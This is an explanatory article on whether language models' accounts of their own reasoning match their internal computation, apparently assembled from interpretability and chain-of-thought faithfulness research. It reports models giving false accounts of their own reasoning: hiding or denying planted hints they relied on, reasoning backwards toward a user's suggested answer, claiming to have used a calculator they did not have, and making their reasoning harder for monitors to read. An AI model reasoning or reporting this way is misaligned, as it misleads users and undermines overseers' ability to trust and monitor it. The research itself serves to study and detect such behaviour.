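# Token-level and mechanism-level awareness in language models: what a model says it is doing and what it does

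## What the distinction is and how each level is measured

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text. People often ask these models how they worked out a sum, why they preferred one answer, or how sure they are. The models reply fluently, but the reply is also predicted text and may not match what the program did a moment earlier. A researcher has to examine the reply and the computation separately and then compare them to find out whether they match.

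*Token-level awareness* is what a model writes about its own process, whether or not it is true. *Mechanism-level awareness* is information about a process or state that is present in the model's computation and affects what the model does, even if the model never writes about it. In both terms, "awareness" has a functional sense and implies nothing about conscious experience. Researchers more often describe this contrast as one between self-report and internal state, or between verbalised and unverbalised information.

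### Tokens, layers and activations

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that their basic training task is to predict which token is most likely to follow a given sequence. One run of the network from input to prediction is a *forward pass*. During that run, the text goes through a stack of layers, and at each layer the model computes a long list of numbers, called *activations*, for every token position. According to *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), two kinds of computation produce activations: multi-layer perceptrons process information within one position, and attention layers move information between positions. At the end, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. The software picks one and appends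 it to the text, and the next pass begins.

A model writes the sentence "I carried the one" over several forward passes, each of which produces one token. When the model writes about an earlier step, it can use the tokens already in the text, as any reader could, or its attention layers can retrieve activations from earlier positions, which readers of the text can't see. It may also use neither and write what people usually write in that context.

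### A sorting program

Suppose a small program receives a list of numbers, prints "sorting by merge sort", and returns the list in order. Merge sort is a standard method that splits a list in half, sorts each half, and merges the two. This program instead looks up the list in a table of answers that its author worked out in advance, and copies out the stored answer. The user sees a correctly sorted list but can't tell from the output that the message is false.

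The author could change the message and the method independently, which allows four versions of the program.

| | The process takes place | The process does not take place |
|---|---|---|
| **The claim appears** | The program prints "sorting by merge sort" and runs a merge sort | The program prints "sorting by merge sort" and reads the answer from the table |
| **The claim does not appear** | The program runs a merge sort and prints only the list | The program reads the answer from the table and prints only the list |

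A language model can describe a process it did not carry out. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 for a short poem about elephants and a description of its creative process. The model listed six steps, and in the last it wrote that it had read the poem aloud several times and adjusted the wording until it felt right. It cannot read anything aloud before it replies, and this version did not draft its reasoning before answering. Comșa and Shanahan allow that some other steps might loosely correspond to what the model did ("thinking about the key characteristics of elephants", for example, to activity in the part of the network that represents elephants). But they judge the account as a whole to be an imitation of human writers, whose descriptions of how they wrote something are common in the training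 text.

The opposite case, in which a model carries out a process without saying so, also occurs in verse. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), describes an experiment by Anthropic researchers on the model Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model wrote a rhyming couplet, candidate rhyme words for the second line were already active inside it at the end of the first, though the text didn't show this. When the researchers suppressed the planned word or inserted another, the second line changed.

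A message can mislead even when it is true. Suppose a programmer replaces the sorting program's lookup table with a real merge sort but leaves the printing line unchanged. The message is now correct, but only by coincidence, because the same line printed the same words when they were false. A better program would look up the name of the running routine and print it. Both programs print the same correct message, but if someone swapped the routine, only the second program's message would change. A report that would change if the state it describes changed is *grounded*. You can't tell whether a report is grounded just by reading it.

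Psychologists found this problem in people long before. In one experiment in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later had to name, among other things, a detergent. The pairs doubled the share of target answers such as "Tide", from 10 to 20 per cent. Nearly all the students could recall the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it. When the experimenters asked directly about the pairs, about a third of the students said the pairs had probably affected their answers, and for some target words more students claimed to have been influenced than could have been. In another experiment, 52 passers-by compared four identical pairs of stockings and chose the rightmost over the leftmost by almost four to one. None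 mentioned position, and nearly all denied that it had affected their choice when the interviewer asked about it.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people answer such questions from general theories about what usually causes what. Sometimes the theory fits and the report is right, which they call "incidentally correct" use of the theory and which is the human version of the hard-coded message. They did not claim that people could never report accurately, and they acknowledged that some subjects may have denied an influence to avoid looking foolish. Critics later faulted the statistics in some of this work. A plausible account that its author did not derive from the process itself is usually called *confabulation*.

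### Measuring the claim

A researcher can record a model's claims before deciding whether they are true. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), a paper on systems that describe a model's activations in prose, applies the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of treating a report as a text that expresses what the subject believes about its own states, and using other evidence to determine whether the states are as described. Recording claims in this way has turned out to be harder than it seems.

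The simplest way to obtain a claim from a model is to ask it directly. The typical error with this method is that asking changes the thing asked about. Martorell and Bianchi (2026) measured this change in *Don't Ask*. They had eight models of 1 to 27 billion parameters each hold 100 ten-turn conversations with another model playing the user. At every turn, they read four states (wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity) from the activations before and after asking the model to rate each one from 0 to 9.

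The question shifted the measured state by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, compared with the same position after an ordinary next message. A question about the length of the previous answer, which doesn't mention feelings, shifted it just as far. The ratings followed the shifted state. Among the combinations of model and state with a reliable positive link, the internal measure explained 13.6 per cent of the variation in ratings when taken after the question, and 2.0 per cent when taken before. A model's rating therefore gives rather little information about its state during the conversation. The models were small by current standards, but within the range tested, larger ones did no better.

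Martorell and Bianchi did not wait for the model to pick a digit. They read the probabilities it gave to all ten possible answers and computed the average they imply:

rating = 0 · p(0) + 1 · p(1) + … + 9 · p(9)

where p(d) is the model's probability for the digit d, rescaled so that the ten sum to 1. A model that divides its probability evenly between 6 and 8 thus receives a 7. The probabilities of fixed answers give a finer measure than a single reply and need no one to interpret them. What they measure is a disposition to produce a certain token, and the error lies in assuming that this disposition reflects the state named in the question. When the researchers pushed the activations along the direction for a state, the rating moved as expected in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state, so the numbers do depend on something internal. But in only 9 of the 32 was the rating tied more closely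 to its own state than to any of the other three. Method matters for confidence too: van Duijn and colleagues note that the confidence a model puts into words and the confidence implied by its token probabilities are different measures.

Much of what models write about themselves is free text, often the *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes before its final answer. Reading thousands of these texts by hand is slow, so researchers commonly have a second language model, an AI judge, decide whether each one contains the claim in question. The judge typically errs by answering a slightly different question from the one the researcher intended.

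*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) shows how much the result can depend on the classifier. Young ran three classifiers over the same 10,276 reasoning texts, all from cases where a planted hint had moved a model to the answer it suggested. Each classifier had to decide whether the text acknowledged the hint. A search for fixed phrases found an acknowledgement in 74.4 per cent of the texts, the same search backed by a panel of three AI judges found one in 82.6 per cent, and Claude Sonnet 4, judging alone, found one in 69.7 per cent. The gap was widest for "sycophancy" hints, which appeal to somebody's opinion. For these, the search and panel found an acknowledgement in 97.3 per cent of texts and Sonnet in 53.9 per cent. The two methods agreed on 56.5 per cent of those texts, when chance would produce about 54 per cent agreement at such rates. The panel method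 accepted an acknowledgement that Sonnet rejected in 883 texts, and the reverse happened in two.

Young attributes the split to the difference between mentioning a hint and depending on it. The phrase search detects that a text mentions the hint, while Sonnet was instructed to judge whether the hint served as a reason for the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) explains why the two differ: a model may repeat a hint word for word and still reason independently, or restate it in order to reject it. The judge in that study, which looked for explicit statements of influence, matched human annotators in 80 per cent of cases. Young does not claim that any of the three classifiers is the correct one. The choice of classifier can change how the models rank (Qwen3.5-27B came first of twelve with the panel and seventh with Sonnet), so a single published percentage of "admissions"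 depends partly on which classifier produced it.

### Measuring the process

The simplest way to test a model's process is to change one thing in the prompt and check whether the answer changes, much as Nisbett and Wilson did with their word pairs. For the sorting program, this would mean giving it a list that the table does not contain. If the answer changes, the altered element influenced it. The method doesn't require looking inside the model, so it works even when developers keep the weights (the learned numbers that define the network) private. However, many different internal processes can produce the same answers. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a story test in which Maxi's chocolate is moved to another cupboard while he is away. A model that correctly predicts where Maxi will look may be tracking his belief, or it may have seen the test in training. Changing the story, for instance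 by making the cupboard doors transparent, narrows the possible explanations, but the evidence remains indirect.

A *probe* is a simple classifier that estimates a property from a model's internal activations. To build one for happiness, Martorell and Bianchi had a model answer neutral questions twice, once instructed to be happy and once instructed to be sad. They averaged the activations for each set of answers, subtracted the sad average from the happy one, and rescaled the difference to get a direction, v, in the space of possible activations. For a new token with activations h, the probe score is the dot product h · v, and a high score places the token towards the happy end.

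A successful probe shows that an investigator can read the information from the activations. Van Duijn and colleagues caution that a sufficiently powerful probe may learn the task itself. An investigator who inspected the sorting program's memory with a tool that can sort would recover the right order from the unsorted list, and might credit the program with the sorting. They also caution that a model may never use the information a probe finds in it. A probe therefore cannot by itself establish mechanism-level awareness, which requires that the information affect what the model does.

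To test whether a direction affects behaviour, researchers intervene on the activations. *Steering* adds a chosen direction v to the activations h, giving h + αv, where α sets the strength and sign of the change. If behaviour shifts as predicted, the direction plays a causal part. A well-known demonstration of intervention, which van Duijn and colleagues recount, involves no self-report. Othello-GPT is a small model trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Nobody gave it the rules or showed it a board, yet probes recovered the position of the pieces from its activations. The first probes were complex enough that they might have computed the board themselves. A later team found that linear probes sufficed when squares were coded as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. When researchers edited the encoded board, the model's moves became legal for the edited board.

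The typical error in steering experiments is to mistake a general disturbance for a specific effect. Strong steering garbles the text. Weaker steering might make a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question, which would ruin an experiment on whether the model notices something. Lindsey (2026) tested for that bias in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, by injecting the same directions while Claude Opus 4.1 answered unrelated questions whose normal answer was "no". The number of "yes" answers did not rise. Martorell and Bianchi compared their probe directions with 20 random directions of equal size in two of their models, and only four of the eight probe effects exceeded all the random ones. Steered states are also artificial, and it is unclear how far findings about them apply to unsteered models.

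*Activation patching* uses states the model reaches on its own. A researcher runs the model on two prompts, say "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is", and copies the activations at one layer and position from the second run into the first. If the model now answers "Rome", that location carried the information that decided the answer. Repeating this across layers and positions shows where the difference between the prompts takes effect. However, the result depends on which prompts are paired. Copying makes no difference for steps the two runs share, which here perhaps include recognising a question about capitals, so a careless reader may conclude that those steps play no part.

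An *attribution graph* tries to map the whole route by which a model produces a given output token. It shows approximately which internal features (patterns of activation that often correspond to something recognisable, such as a rhyme word) contributed to that token. The method in Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* replaces the network's multi-layer perceptrons, which are hard to read, with more interpretable components that approximate them, then traces contributions through this "replacement model" instead of the original. The typical error is therefore that the graph describes the replacement model at a point where the original does something else. Graphs made with the software package *circuit-tracer* include error nodes for what the replacement model fails to reproduce, and researchers can use the package to set a feature to a chosen value and check whether the model's output changes as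 the graph predicts. The first graphs also did not explain why attention moved information where it did, a gap that Kamath and colleagues set out to fill. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) claims only that the graphs "(partially) reveal" the steps a model took.

Van Duijn and colleagues rate evidence from interventions as the strongest kind and the scarcest. Gathering it requires access to a model's weights, so most outside researchers can do so only on small models and narrow tasks. For the largest commercial systems, this evidence comes mainly from the companies that built them, and others cannot easily repeat the work.

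### Four criteria for an introspective report

A claim found with one set of methods can match a process found with the other even if the claim is hard-coded. The sorting program's message would match if the program really ran a merge sort. Lindsey therefore requires more than a match. On his definition, a model shows *introspective awareness* when it describes some aspect of its internal state and the description meets four criteria.

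*Accuracy* requires the description to be correct. A model fails this requirement when it claims knowledge it does not have or denies knowledge it has. Gemini's reading aloud also fails it.

*Grounding* requires the description to depend causally on the state, so that a different state would have led to a different description. Lindsey's example of a failure is a model that correctly calls itself a transformer-based language model because it was trained to, without inspecting its own state. Steering is the natural test because it changes the state without changing the question. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) applies Lindsey's criteria to its own task. It compares runs with and without an injected change, and varies where in the text the change occurs, to see whether the model's reports change accordingly.

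*Internality* excludes reports based on the model's own earlier output. If steering makes a model dwell on one topic, it may remark after a few sentences that it seems obsessed. The remark is accurate and depends on the altered state, but the model, like any other reader, could have inferred it from what it had just written. A related idea is *privileged access*, which is information about a model's state that the model can use and that an outsider given the same text cannot obtain equally well. Researchers disagree over whether introspection requires privileged access. Comșa and Shanahan require only that a report be accurate and causally linked to the state, and they allow that link to run through the model's earlier output.

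*Metacognitive representation* is the most demanding criterion. Imagine that a researcher stimulates the part of a network that drives it to write "love" and then asks what it is thinking about. The model begins "I am thinking about", as almost any answer would, and the stimulation then makes the next word "love". The report is accurate and grounded, and the model did not get it by reading its earlier output. But the model had no internal representation of the thought as a thought before it wrote the word. Lindsey requires such a representation, which others call a second-order representation.

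Lindsey tests this criterion indirectly by asking whether the model notices an unexpected thought. Pushing the model towards "love" does not itself produce an answer to that question, so a correct "yes" requires a further step. He states that this does not demonstrate the representation itself. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) describes a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the overall size of an internal state exceeds a threshold, which shows how small the further step could be. Such a rule could detect interventions reliably without monitoring the state as such, and its reports would look the same as those of a system that did monitor it.

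## Claude's account of how it does arithmetic

A two-digit sum is enough to test accuracy, the first of Lindsey's criteria. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024, adds 36 and 59, then asked the model how it had done so. The model's sum, 95, was correct, but its account of the method was mostly false.

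### Making an attribution graph

An attribution graph traces an answer through a replacement model. The interpretable part of the replacement model here was a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features, of which about 235 on average were active at any one token. Many of these features respond to something a person can name, such as a number that ends in 6, whereas a single neuron usually has several unrelated functions. The researchers label each feature from the texts that activate it.

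For each prompt, the researchers add error nodes for whatever the replacement model misses, and they take the attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on the others, directly from the original model. With these patterns fixed, the effects of different features simply add up. If a feature s has activation a(s), its contribution to a later feature t is

contribution of s to t = a(s) · w(s, t)

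where w(s, t) is the strength of the connection between them on that prompt. In the graph, the features are nodes and these contributions are arrows, traced back from one output token to the words of the prompt. The full graph is too large to read, so the researchers remove whatever contributed little and group similar features by hand.

To check a finished graph against the original model, the researchers set a group of features in that model to a negative multiple of their usual activation. They choose the labels and groups before measuring the results. The way the procedure holds earlier layers fixed guarantees that some of these checks will pass, so the researchers rely most on changes in the model's output.

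### Two paths to 95

Arithmetic suits this method because researchers can test a feature on every possible case. Lindsey and colleagues ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and recorded how active each feature was at the equals sign. They plotted each feature's activity on a square, with one number along each axis. A feature that responds to the size of the sum appears as a diagonal band, and one that responds to the last digits appears as a regular grid.

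For 36 + 59, one path through the graph estimates the size of the sum. Features for adding a number near 57 feed a feature for adding a number near 36 to one near 60, which feeds a feature for a sum near 92. The labels and the estimate are both approximate.

The other path determines the last digit. Features for a number ending in 9 feed a feature that combines an ending of 6 with an ending of 9, which feeds a feature for sums that end in 5. Neither path is enough to determine the answer alone, but 95 is the only number ending in 5 that is close to 92. Both paths raise the probability of "95", and together they make it the model's answer. A more detailed version of the graph also contains a path of intermediate precision.

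The features in the middle of each path work like entries in a lookup table: they link a particular pair of inputs to a property of the result. The model needs them because a feature becomes active only when the total of its inputs is positive. Suppose one feature had to detect every sum equal to 5, using a contribution f from the first number and g from the second. It would have to be active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3. However,

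[f(1) + g(4)] + [f(2) + g(3)] = [f(1) + g(3)] + [f(2) + g(4)]

If both brackets on the left are positive, at least one on the right must be positive too, so the feature would also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. So no single feature can go straight from two numbers to their sum. Instead, the model has memorised individual pairs, much as children memorise the addition table for one-digit numbers, and several pairs then feed into one feature for the result.

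Interventions on the original model largely supported this map. When the researchers suppressed the features for an ending of 6, the whole last-digit path weakened, while the size estimate stayed mostly intact. The model then confidently answered 98, which has the correct tens digit but the last digit that 9 + 9 would give. Suppressing the features for an ending of 9 produced 91, though the same logic predicts 92, and the researchers warn against reading too much into the exact digits. When they suppressed the approximate features for 36 and 59, the size estimate weakened but the last-digit path did not.

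The feature that pairs 6 with 9 is also active in text that contains no written sum. In one academic reference, the model had to predict the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the answer is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one that pairs 9 with 9, the model predicted 1998.

### The method Claude described

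The researchers asked Claude in a chat to give the sum of 36 and 59 in one word, and then asked how it had got the answer. Claude replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. The researchers also traced how the model produced 95 in this chat and found the same features as before, so the conversational setting had not caused it to switch to the schoolbook method.

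| | The method Claude described | The method in the graph |
|---|---|---|
| **Last digit** | 6 + 9 = 15, so write 5 | A memorised pair: endings of 6 and 9 give an ending of 5 |
| **Tens digit** | 3 + 5 + 1 = 9 | An estimate that the whole sum is near 92 |
| **Link between the two** | A carried 1 | Both paths favour 95 |
| **Order** | One column after the other | Both paths at once |

The description is partly right, since the model does combine the 6 and the 9 separately, but the graph has no carried 1. The stronger evidence against a carry is that the estimate of the sum's size survived when the researchers disabled the last-digit path. In the schoolbook method, the tens digit depends on the result of the ones column. The answer of 98 does not itself rule out a carry, because 9 + 9 also carries a 1 and the schoolbook method would give 98 too.

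Claude replied in the first person and the past tense, so a user would naturally take the reply as a description of what had happened, even if the question was ambiguous. A teacher who asks "How did you get that?" often wants working that justifies the answer, and carrying the 1 does justify 95.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learned each skill. In their explanation, it learned to explain sums by imitating training text in which people describe carrying, while repeated adjustments to its weights produced a method of adding that nobody had written down for it to imitate. Anthropic's plain-language account of the research, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), says only that the mismatch "may" reflect this difference.

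If the explanation is correct, Claude's reply is like the hard-coded message in the sorting program, because the model would write about carrying no matter how it had added the numbers. A direct test would change the features used for addition and check whether the description also changed. The published comparison shows only that the description doesn't match the graph, so we know the description is inaccurate but not where it came from.

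### Three chains of thought

Claude explained how it added 36 and 59 after it had given the answer, so the explanation could not have affected the answer. A chain of thought comes before the answer, and the model can use the steps it has written to produce the rest. Lindsey and colleagues examined three chains of thought by Claude 3.5 Haiku to see whether the written steps matched the model's computation.

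In the first, the model had to find the square root of 0.64. It wrote that it would use the square root of 64, and the graph showed that it did compute this root as an intermediate step.

The second problem required the cosine of 23,423, which the model cannot compute directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none. The researchers found no sign of a calculation in the graph and concluded that the model had probably guessed. They call this "bullshitting", following the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used the word for statements made without regard for their truth.

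Even a guess might involve some computation that the graph does not show. For example, cosines of random angles tend to lie near 1 or −1. About 29 per cent are above 0.9 or below −0.9, though those two bands make up only 10 per cent of the possible range. A model that had learned this pattern could favour certain digits without calculating the cosine. The claim about the calculator would still be false, which can be established without the graph.

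The third problem involved the same cosine, but the user claimed to have worked out the final answer by hand and suggested 4. The model's reasoning included multiplying the cosine by 5, so the result would be 4 only if the cosine were 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8. The model wrote 0.8, although the correct value, with the angle in radians, is about 0.755. According to the graph, the model took the 4 from the user's suggestion and the 5 from both the question and its own text about multiplying by 5, then divided 4 by 5. It had worked backwards from the answer to the cosine, even though its written steps run in the opposite order. The researchers call this motivated reasoning.

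The researchers tested the graph by suppressing each group of features in it. In every case, the features that depended on that group became less active. Suppressing the features for "4 ÷ 5 gives 0.8", or those that promote the digit 8, made the model less likely to begin the value with an 8. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 also moved the model's response away from 0.8.

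The researchers then varied the answer that the user suggested, a test that requires no access to the model's activations. In the cosine problem, the model's chain of thought consistently ended at whatever number the user had suggested. When the researchers added varying suggestions to the square-root problem, the model still computed the root of 64 as 8 and always reached the correct answer, despite some second-guessing. Other researchers have since run similar tests with planted cues on a much larger scale.

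These experiments show that the suggested answer determined the written steps, but not why the model used the suggestion. Lindsey and colleagues speculate that features related to flattery or to the use of hints may be involved, but their graphs could not show this because the attention patterns were fixed.

### What the graphs can miss

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and the researchers call them a biased sample. They offer each case as proof that a mechanism exists in a particular context, without claiming to know how often it occurs. Even in these cases, the graphs capture only a small part of what the model does. According to Anthropic, understanding the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words took a few hours of human effort.

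Fixing the attention patterns can hide the most important step. Given a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the model correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph traced the answer back to the letter B in the prompt but did not show how the model had recognised 1945 as the right year. Error nodes can hide just as much. When the researchers gave the model a request with scrambled spelling, almost every node over the scrambled words was an error node, so they could not trace why the model refused. The graphs also leave out inactive features by default, though a feature sometimes matters because another one has switched it off.

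These gaps matter more for some examples than for others. The evidence for backward reasoning is positive, because the researchers found the features, suppressed them and saw the answer change. In the calculator example, the conclusion that the model guessed rests on the absence of a visible calculation, which is weaker evidence when so much of the computation is out of view. The evidence in the addition example falls in between, because interventions confirm that the two paths contribute to the answer but don't rule out a carry in the part of the computation that the graph misses.

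The researchers add that the chain-of-thought examples were somewhat artificial, and that they had a clear guess about what they would find. Someone checking a model for hidden reasoning would usually have no such guess and would have far more text to examine.

### Arithmetic in other models

Later work supports the view that language models add with a collection of partial rules. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, studied three of Meta's Llama 3 models, which date from the same period as Claude 3.5 Haiku. They looked for neurons that respond to simple patterns, such as a result within a certain range or with a certain remainder. A small set of these neurons was active whether the problem appeared as symbols, Python code or a story. When a model solved a problem in one form and failed in another, the researchers copied the activations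 of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97 per cent of the failures in addition and subtraction. The matter is not settled, however, because the paper lists several competing explanations of how models do arithmetic, including Anthropic's two paths.

Other studies have looked for the carried 1. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) found that simple probes could read carries from the activations of a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) located separate circuits for the ones, tens and hundreds digits and tested whether they also handle carries. In one test, the researchers took the sum 347 + 231, which needs no carry, and replaced the activity of the ones-digit circuit with its activity from 347 + 415, which needs one. The results suggested that the digit circuits work largely independently and that the model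 handles carries elsewhere. A language model can therefore contain information about carries, but these findings do not settle whether it uses that information as the schoolbook method requires.

Most of the evidence about how newer commercial models do arithmetic comes from their mistakes. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) gave several models 100 addition problems at each length from 1 to 100 digits and asked for just the answer. Accuracy fell well below 100 per cent as the numbers grew longer, though not always steadily. Two kinds of error accounted for 87.9 per cent of the mistakes by Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9 per cent of those by GPT-5 and 92.4 per cent of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one kind, the model shifted one number sideways, so the wrong digits lined up. In the other, it carried a 1 when a column added up to only 9, or failed to carry when the column added up to 10.

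These borderline carries seemed to go wrong independently of one another. If a model fails each with probability p, its chance of getting through n of them is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 2 per cent, for example, a sum with ten borderline columns has an 82 per cent chance of a correct answer. The models may use the schoolbook method and make occasional mistakes, or they may only estimate whether the lower digits pass the threshold. The errors are compatible with either method, because both would fail most often in borderline cases.

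*The Shape of Addition* (2026) likewise treats a digit that is too low by 1 as a lost carry and one that is too high by 1 as an invented carry. That inference assumes the model otherwise adds each column correctly. The exception among the systems Bie and colleagues tested was a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. It usually computed the sum with a short Python script and did much better. If that system wrote that it had used a calculator, that would usually be close to true.

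A model may not use the same method for every sum. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) proposes a formula for how accuracy declines as problems get longer. For ordinary addition, the formula fitted two of the models but failed completely for Gemini Pro. When the researchers made Gemini Pro follow a fixed digit-by-digit procedure, the formula fitted that model too. They suspect that it normally switches between methods depending on the length of the numbers, in which case no single description of how it adds could be true of all its answers.

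*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) adds that a model can acquire better internal representations of numbers without learning a general procedure. In its experiments, accuracy still collapsed on numbers with more digits.

No other team appears to have published a direct replication of Anthropic's comparison between how a model adds and how it says it adds, so the finding still depends on one model and one sum. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* repeats the tracing method on a mechanism researchers already understood. This tests the method but not the model's description of itself.

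The closest study, *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026), compared internal and written carries in Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, at successive stages of training. Dalton did not ask the model afterwards how it reached its answers. Probes could read the carries from its activations, but attempts to change them mostly failed. Dalton chose pairs of problems in which switching a carry should alter exactly one digit of the answer. The more successful method learned which part of an activation to swap, and it produced the predicted answer in 12.5 per cent of 64 pairs at the final stage of training and 1.6 per cent at the earliest. Replacing whole activations never produced the predicted answer. The model may spread the information too widely for such interventions, or Dalton may have intervened in the wrong places.

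The carries that the model wrote in its chain of thought had a clearer effect. Dalton found that blocking the fully trained model's attention to these statements changed its later predictions more than blocking its attention to randomly chosen passages. This model's chains of thought also led to more correct answers than those from earlier stages of training, even when an earlier version of the model read them and gave the final answer. At the middle stage, the model was about as sensitive to its written carries, but writing out its reasoning did not improve its accuracy as much.

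## Explanations that leave out a planted cue

In the cosine problem, Claude's written steps led to whatever answer the user had suggested. Researchers test for this more generally by adding a *cue*, a piece of text or formatting that points to one answer, and measuring how much it changes the model's answers. Then they check whether the model mentions the cue when it explains itself. Because they planted the cue, they know at least one thing that affected the answer, which they rarely know with an ordinary question.

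### Cue experiments since 2023

Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced the design in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they added biases to prompts with questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Some prompts attributed an answer to an authority, and others included worked examples whose answers followed a positional pattern. The models' answers shifted with the bias, but their chains of thought never mentioned it.

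In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic extended the test to reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought before they answer. They planted six types of hint in multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases where a hint had changed the answer. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25 per cent of these cases. DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39 per cent. The chains of thought that left the hint out tended to be longer than those that acknowledged it, so a lack of space does not explain the omissions. Further training that rewarded only the outcome made a model exploit hints more often, but the model still mentioned them less than 2 per cent of the time.

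*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes reasoning models that explicitly denied seeing a hint they were demonstrably using, writing "I don't see any hints in this question."

Young repeated the Anthropic test on 12 models with publicly available weights. Each model first answered 498 four-option questions without a hint. Young then picked one wrong option per question at random and added a hint pointing to it. Young counted the hint as influential if the model changed its answer to that option. This happened 10,276 times, and the resulting chains of thought are the ones on which Young's classifiers disagreed so widely. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, the share that acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Size explained little of the difference, as two models with 32 billion parameters scored 56.3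 and 81.0 per cent.

| What the hint told the model | Acknowledged in the chain of thought |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5 per cent |
| A Stanford professor believes this option is correct | 53.9 per cent |
| Tags in the question mark this option as the answer | 69.9 per cent |
| The automated grader expects this option | 77.7 per cent |
| Unauthorised access to the answer key revealed this option | 79.4 per cent |

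Young's sixth hint moved the chosen option to the top of the list without adding any text, so the judge had no wording to look for. Models were most likely to omit hints that exert social pressure and least likely to omit those that involve breaking a rule, although Young had expected them to omit the subtler hints most often. An earlier study of DeepSeek-R1, by Cornish and Rogers, found a similar divide on 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones.

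In Young's experiment, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints in 74.8 per cent of cases, nearly twice Anthropic's figure for the same model. Young suggests three reasons: the new hints were more explicit, the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the provider may have updated the model in the meantime.

### Reasoning before an answer and explanations after it

All these experiments examined chains of thought. Since a model can use that text when it answers, a cue may influence the answer by shaping the reasoning, even if the reasoning never mentions the cue. For example, a model that has read a professor's opinion might argue more favourably for the professor's option, then choose it because of that written argument.

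*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* objects that a missing cue may make an account incomplete without making it false, because any account of a computation spread over billions of numbers must leave things out. In tests on three small models, at least 80 per cent of the chains of thought behind a switched answer did not mention the cue, but some of this text still carried part of the cue's influence on the answer.

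They also checked whether a model would mention the cue if it had more attempts. If c of n sampled responses mention it, the chance that at least one of k attempts does so is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses from n. With 16 attempts, this chance came close to 90 per cent for Google's Gemma 3 4B when the cue was a professor's opinion. It stayed below 50 per cent for the other two models, and extra attempts hardly helped when the cue was a metadata tag or a pattern of black squares.

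The result for Gemma shows that the model can mention the professor, but not that it does so reliably. A model that mentions a cue in only 13 per cent of its responses has about an 89 per cent chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 responses, but someone who reads a single response will usually not see the cue mentioned.

Reasoning models also separate their chain of thought from the reply the user sees. Young found words associated with each hint in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of the replies. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93.0 per cent and zero. Young takes this to suggest that models recognise a hint's influence and then suppress it. The word counts do not establish this, because a chain of thought can mention a hint without relying on it, and a short reply has little room to mention anything. Still, a user who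 sees only the reply will miss most of the mentions.

Developers read chains of thought to catch misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, partly because Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in it.

When a model explains an answer it has already given, as Claude did when it described carrying the 1, a further computation produces the explanation. The question and answer are already in the text by then, and this computation need not draw on whatever decided the answer. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (September 2026) asks what evidence would show that a model had used the planted cue again while writing such an explanation.

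### An expert opinion as the cue

The experiment used 2,116 multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench Hard. One added sentence told the model that a domain expert had reviewed the question and concluded that the answer was X, where X was always a wrong option. Each model answered every question with and without this sentence. The *flip rate* is the difference between the two results:

flip rate = P(answer is X, with the cue) − P(answer is X, without the cue)

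With the cue, Meta's Llama-3.2-1B chose the named option on 1,111 of the 2,116 questions, or 52.5 per cent. Its flip rate was 29.7 points, so without the cue it must have chosen the same option about 22.8 per cent of the time:

52.5 − 22.8 = 29.7

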